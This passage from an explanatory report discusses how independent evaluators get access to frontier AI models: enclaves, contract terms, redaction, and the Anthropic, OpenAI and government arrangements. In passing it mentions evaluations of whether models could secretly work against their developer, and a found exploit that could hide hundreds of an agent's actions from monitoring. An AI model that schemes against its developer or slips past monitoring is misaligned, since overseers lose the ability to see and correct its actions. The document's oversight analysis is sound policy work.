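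Google also owned the model and ran both the cloud service and the service that signed and verified the enclave's report about its software. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private keys. None of this suggests that Google looked at the questions, but an enclave protects an evaluator best when the cloud provider has no stake in the test, and AVERI was testing Google's own model. Running the enclave on another company's cloud and having someone else check the report would be an improvement, although Google would then have to trust a competitor's machines with its weights.

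An enclave adds less than 5% to computing time, according to Trask and colleagues, who use a 2023 figure from NVIDIA, the chip's maker. They name legal agreements and code review as the main burdens but don't say how many hours these took. The parties may be able to reuse much of that work if they run the same code again, so an enclave makes more sense for a test repeated on every new model than for one run only once.

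Larger models need many chips working together, and someone who watches the timing of messages between the chips might learn about the model's design. Neither trial included fine-tuning, so Harbour Lab would still have to use a remote session and assume that the developer can see its questions. It could hold back the questions it most wants to reuse.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, proposes an enclave that would let evaluators study a model's internal activity without seeing its weights. The design limits how much information can leave the enclave. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides and intends to use the results in voluntary standards.

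Even a perfect enclave would not prove that the model inside is the one customers use. The evaluator can compare the two by repeating some questions from an ordinary customer account. The developer will be able to see those questions, so the evaluator should use only ones it is willing to reveal.

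## Settling who chooses evaluators and what they may publish

An enclave can stop a developer from reading an evaluator's questions, but the developer may still choose the evaluator and decide how much of the result the public sees. Suppose Harbour Lab finds that the model gives useful advice on making a pathogen once someone has removed its safeguards. The public may never learn this if the contract lets the developer approve the report, but if Harbour Lab may publish everything, criminals may learn which fine-tuning examples removed the safeguards. The two sides should agree on the terms before the test, because afterwards each will know which terms suit it.

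### Terms that can protect a secret or hide a fault

An access agreement has to settle at least eight points. A developer can have a good reason to be strict on each one, but can also use that strictness to hide a fault.

| Term | Legitimate use | How it can hide a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Keeps out people who might misuse the access | The developer picks someone lenient, or weak in the relevant field |
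| Scope | Keeps evaluators away from systems they don't need to see | The fault is just outside the agreed question |
| Length | Limits the time in which a login can leak | Evaluators run out of time to follow up odd results |
| Staff interviews | Stops staff from revealing unrelated product plans | Nobody interviews the employee who knows about the problem |
| Redaction | Removes training methods and unfixed weaknesses | Removes the evidence for an unwelcome finding |
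| Delay | Gives the developer time to fix a weakness | The report appears after the model's release |
| Payment | Pays for skilled staff and secure equipment | The evaluator softens its findings to win the next contract |
| Work for rivals | Stops evaluators from carrying methods to a competitor | The evaluator depends on one client and can't compare companies |

A restriction is harder to abuse if the agreement gives a reason for it that someone else can check. Harbour Lab's agreement could list the kinds of information the developer may remove within ten working days, such as the fine-tuning examples. Harbour Lab would mark each cut in the published report and say whether a conclusion depends on the removed information. If the two disagree, a reviewer whom both accepted at the start would read the full text and decide. For interviews, the agreement could rule out certain topics and let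 Harbour Lab choose whom to interview.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluation in September 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" the same month, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

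Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR employees access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table gives the terms as the companies and evaluators have stated them. Anthropic's terms appear in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's statements at length.

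| Agreement | What the evaluator examines | Access and its limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
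| OpenAI and METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and results | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
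| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Goodfire's own software, used inside OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Anthropic's agreement with METR covers the company's conduct, while each of OpenAI's four agreements starts from a technical question. As thezvi points out, none of the four involves checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had wanted to study incidents inside OpenAI, and the company acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run, so it can investigate unexpected findings there, but the agreement doesn't allow it to follow the same problem into another run.

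Under unusual interview terms, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps Apollo from reporting rumours as findings, but it also lets OpenAI block a true account of a fault that left no other evidence. Apollo may still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions.

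Anthropic is stricter with evaluators it knows less well. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. A new evaluator therefore has to earn the right to publish a critical report by writing reports that Anthropic approves, which may teach it to be cautious.

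### The negotiations over editorial control

The companies sought more control in the talks than they eventually announced. In September, Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's position had changed in some of its talks by 8 October.

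The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One of the people said the proposals included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company has excluded it for working with the other. Barring individuals from working at two companies at once would protect secrets nearly as well as barring whole organisations, and would still let an organisation compare companies.

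Anthropic replied that Reuters' account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. These are narrower denials than they seem, since neither company said it had never asked for more control. However, Reuters' sources were anonymous, and only the terms the companies signed matter to a reader.

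### What redaction has removed so far

A developer can remove much of an evaluator's evidence even without a veto over its conclusions. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

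Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument for some redactions, but outsiders can't judge whether it justifies all of them without seeing what Anthropic removed.

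The redactions didn't prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. McCandlish said the assessment was separate from the embedded programme, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will use its narrower redaction rights in that programme.

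The public learned less from an earlier review at OpenAI. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, though they expected more openness in future. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell how much OpenAI removed or how important it was.

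The public summary of that review appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the testing ended, and described the system as it had been on 21 July. The evaluators had found an exploit that could hide hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring, so there was good reason to delay publication until OpenAI had patched it. But OpenAI had been expanding the system meanwhile, and the evaluators hadn't verified the patches. Readers learned how weak the monitoring had been three months earlier, but had to rely on OpenAI's account of its current state. An agreement should set a publication deadline and let the evaluator retest any fix the developer wants the report to mention.

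Evaluators can also censor themselves. METR and Redwood had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their report and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The worry came from knowing that the next investigation would need a developer's permission, not from any contract term.

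### The criticism that developers choose their examiners

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made the same point to Reuters, saying that evaluators have privileged access and know that "it comes at a cost". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic's leaders compare their arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the bank. The daily work may be similar, but a bank can't choose its supervisor or decide not to renew the arrangement.

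OpenAI drew sharper criticism because its terms fell further short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule will probably deter employees who want to report a problem quietly.

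The restriction is more worrying because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety employees. thezvi writes that the stated grounds involved improperly sharing information while working with outsiders, and suggests that the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking openly. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and knows the process from the inside, though he has an obvious grievance. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

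In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Some vetting is hard to avoid, since the Mythos intruders reportedly got in with a contractor's login. The developer could vet people for security and let the evaluator judge their skill or opinions. The developer should have to give a reason for each refusal, and the evaluator should be free to publish the number of refusals.

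OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. The table partly supports this, since Apollo can examine unreleased models and training data that few outsiders have seen. But her defence holds only if OpenAI has chosen the right claims to test.

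Payment creates a similar problem. Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to embed evaluators, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding but says that neither exists yet. Anthropic's own test of independence, given in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may have trouble meeting the last condition because it is the largest user of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code.

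METR is funded by donations and takes no fees for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes. Much of its work would be impossible without these, so METR still depends on developers, though less than it would if they paid it. Goodfire could have had a much closer tie to a developer. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An agreement should require evaluators to publish such ties along with their findings.

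### Governments as gatekeepers

A government may object to an evaluator that a developer wants to use. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. The institute usually tests leading models before release. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published the article.

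A senior US official told Politico that the developers were American and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. That explains who has the right to go first, but not what harm an early British test would do. Security is a better argument for the policy. A new model might find serious flaws in software that the US government uses, and officials would want to know this before anyone abroad does, even an ally. Each extra group of testers also adds logins that an attacker could steal.

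The British institute's spokesperson answered that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Holding a model back from the British institute also removes a second opinion while it could still affect the release. If two institutes work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a particular fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 84%, compared with 60% if only one tests. The policy would do much less harm if the British tests started a few days after the American ones but still finished before the release.

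Before the request, Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, from every organisation outside the United States. It was the first time the British institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, though the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute relies on arrangements with developers, so when Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1, it could not test the model before release.

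Governments can also cut off access to a model that is already public. On 12 June, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the official grounds were national security and a disputed jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. The order would have suddenly cut off any foreign researcher on an evaluator's team, so access agreements should specify what happens to an unfinished test if a government intervenes.

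RUSI doesn't object to governments testing models, but it criticizes a US executive order of June 2026 that gives the government early access to models above a classified threshold. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't see or challenge the criteria. RUSI also warns that without a shared standard, companies have to negotiate with governments one by one, and that giving officials early access may help a company win government contracts. A government that both buys a model and decides who may test it has its own reasons to prefer an evaluation that gets little publicity.

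### Taking the choice away from the developer

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026, does little to change who chooses evaluators. The one-page accord lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no rules on how companies should run the reviews. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and a company can keep that pledge by picking its own evaluator. OpenAI already counts its November agreements towards its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

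European law goes further by letting the EU's AI Office demand information and evaluate a general-purpose model, either itself or through independent experts (Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act). The developer doesn't select these experts, and the legal basis is public. But companies that follow the EU's code of practice still appoint their own evaluators, and the office doesn't have to evaluate every model. RUSI also notes that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. They may volunteer information to a friendly evaluator that they would give the office only when asked.

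Developers could instead give access to an intermediary that decides which evaluators get it. The intermediary could also collect fees from all developers and pay the evaluators, which would provide the pooled funding Anthropic says it wants. The University of Michigan plays a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. An intermediary removes the evaluator's reason to please a particular developer, but if membership is voluntary, a developer that dislikes its choices can leave.

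*Accreditation* means that an outside body certifies evaluators who meet set standards of skill, security and independence. Suppose five evaluators have a 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% chance of finding a certain fault. A developer that wants a report with few findings, or that finds the least thorough evaluator easiest to work with, chooses the first. If accreditation requires at least a 50% chance, the same developer chooses the 50% evaluator. If the accrediting body also assigns one of the three remaining evaluators at random, the average chance rises to 60%. These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure an evaluator's skill so exactly, but the example shows why a developer can still choose the least thorough evaluator on an approved list.

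| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Whether the developer can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The developer | It has pledged not to, but the accord sets no terms for the review |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The US government examines the model | Yes, since the order is formally voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The EU's AI Office | No |
| Voluntary intermediary | The intermediary | Yes, by leaving |
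| Accreditation alone | The developer, from an approved list | Yes, unless a law requires an evaluation |
| Legal duty, with an accredited evaluator assigned at random | The accrediting body | No |

The last row addresses the problem most directly, but it moves the power to whoever runs the accrediting body. A government could refuse to accredit foreign evaluators, as the White House reportedly kept the British institute waiting, and large developers could lobby for standards that suit them. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make both easier to detect. The evaluators' own demands would still matter, because even an evaluator assigned by lot can produce a useless report if the developer edits it. In September more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

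The customer-service firm can get some of the benefit without a new law. It can ask its largest business customer to choose the evaluator from three that the firm has checked for security. The firm can then pay the full fee in advance and agree that the customer will receive the report at the same time it does. The firm can still ask for unfixed weaknesses to be left out of any public version, but it can't keep them from the customer who relies on the assistant.
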